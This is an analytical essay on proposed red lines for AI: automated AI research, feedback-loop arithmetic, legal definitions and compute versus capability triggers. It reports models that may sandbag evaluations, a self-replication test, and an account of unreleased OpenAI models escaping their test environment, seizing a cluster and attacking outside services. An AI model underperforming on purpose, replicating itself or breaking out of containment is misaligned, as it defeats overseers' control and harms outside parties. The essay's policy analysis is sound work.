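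Companies use a different kind of margin when they apply stricter rules because they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a line, as OpenAI did with Astra. IDAIS would make this a general duty by requiring developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. This at least removes the temptation to avoid checking. But a margin only protects against errors whose size someone can estimate, and a model that deliberately underperforms might be hiding a little capability or a lot.

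### AI that does AI research

Automated AI research deserves the closest attention because it is the only candidate that could speed up its own development. Enriched uranium does not make the next batch easier to enrich. The nearest nuclear parallel is a breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it uses, but doubling a stock that way typically takes a decade or more. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to stop AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. They cite forecasters whose median dates for such a system ranged from 2028 to 2033.

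Some evidence suggests that this is close. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a weakness. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) describes an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which the company's models improved performance by 97% in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. The report also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to slow automated AI development.

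Other evidence suggests that all this has not yet made AI improve much faster. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but independent measurements by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, while the rest goes on as before, research as a whole speeds up by:

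1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

With s at 26%, even an infinitely fast AI would speed up research by only about 1.35 times, because people still have to do the other 74%. The AI's share would have to reach 50% before a doubling was possible. This calculation is crude, since Claude also helps with work that it does not lead, but it shows that the index could rise a long way without triggering Anthropic's twofold test. Beyond 50%, the maximum speedup would grow quickly, to tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%.

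What happens after full automation depends on a feedback loop, the subject of a September 2026 paper by Cunningham and co-authors. Economists have a standard way to think about such loops. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort from the same chips. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

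| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

If the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, but if it is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the loop could overcome these diminishing returns.

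The table leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million automated researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data from four AI companies. One analysis suggested that extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but another suggested that they could not. IFP adds that data might run short, or that gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. Full automation might then only keep progress at its present rate.

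A more unusual doubt is whether an AI would want to improve itself. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that an AI able to do so would have reason to fear a more capable successor, much as people do, because the successor might have other goals and no need for its maker. This is a good argument about an AI acting on its own initiative, which is what the IDAIS red line covers. It applies less to the way AI research is being automated now, by companies that train models to do the work and tell them to do it. An AI might also agree to build a successor if it thought it could control the result, as its developers think they can.

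### Drawing the line around automated research

A ban on AIs improving AIs has to define what it covers. *A Narrow Path* proposes such a ban, and one commenter thought it would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that it had narrowed the policy to "found systems", meaning AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. The commenter pointed out that this still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

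The bill would make automated AI research a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, if an AI acts with "material autonomy". An AI has material autonomy when it influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Under this test, a programmer could still use an AI assistant to write training code. The offence would also cover research on chip design if it is meant to produce hardware for AI.

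Under the bill, the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic might be a crime or legal depending on when a person approved it, regardless of how fast it improves the next model. A manager who approved every plan an AI proposed, without time to understand it, would keep the company within the law but barely slow the feedback loop. Inspectors could read approval records, which is more than they can do for most abilities, but they would only be confirming that someone had signed off.

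IFP would regulate the effect more gently. It wants the government to identify in advance the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers or making further automation safer. This would keep the benefits of existing models and might be easier to pass, since people who doubt that a speed-up will come lose nothing by agreeing to the threshold. But the incentives would have to outweigh what a company expected to gain by being first, which could be enormous in a runaway loop.

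### Triggers that have already gone off

Several of the proposed red lines look less like future limits than like descriptions of 2026.

| Proposed trigger | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-replication (IDAIS) | Researchers claimed a crossing in 2024, though only in a test |
| Autonomous cyberattack (IDAIS) | Probably crossed, depending on what counts as serious harm |
| Critical cybersecurity ability (OpenAI) | Crossed, by OpenAI's own judgement |
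| Matching people across a broad range of tasks (Sanders and Casar) | Arguably crossed, depending on which people |
| Twofold speed-up of AI development (Anthropic) | Not crossed, according to Anthropic |
| Automated AI research (ControlAI) | Unclear, depending on human approval |
| Consistent deception of regulators (IDAIS) | No agreed test |

The claim about self-replication comes from Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They gave two openly released models, from Meta and Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model started a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. But copying files on a machine they have been given is much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to delete the copies. A treaty would have to distinguish between the two, which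 IDAIS's wording doesn't do.

It is harder to dispute that the red line on cyberattacks has been crossed. IFP recounts that in July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environment, take over an OpenAI computing cluster and attack outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. The red line was not law, so crossing it triggered no automatic response. Even if it had been binding, OpenAI would have discovered the violation only once it had happened.

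A compute limit would have applied much earlier. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is over the MIRI draft's limit. OpenAI declared Astra's cyber abilities Critical more than four years later. The compute limit would have banned every model developers trained above it in between, including GPT-4 and most of the models people now use at work, while the Critical threshold would have allowed them. On that comparison, the compute limit forbids far more harmless work.

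A capability rule is not always the narrower one, though. Under ControlAI's bill, courts would presume a substantial risk whenever someone's work had led to a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. An improvement would count as material if an expert would call it meaningful, and there is no fixed level of ability below which developers are safe. Almost every new general model is meaningfully better at programming, and so at hacking, than the one before. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably, but many companies would not want to risk prosecution.

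The capability trigger fails sooner, because it can miss the first dangerous model. If the test comes after training, the weights already exist when the danger is discovered, and by then someone may have stolen them or the model may have acted. A compute limit fails later and more gradually, as algorithms become more efficient. At the threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a dangerous ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after roughly four years, and at the sixfold rate after roughly two and a half.

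Regulators could use both, with a compute threshold to identify the runs worth watching and inspectors testing copies of the model at intervals during training. The MIRI draft has a version of this in its middle tier, and IDAIS asks governments to register models above a compute or capability threshold. Interim tests would catch abilities that develop gradually, but not those that appear only when someone gives the finished model better tools. The tests also take time, and a large data centre could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations within a day, so inspectors would need the power to pause the run during testing.
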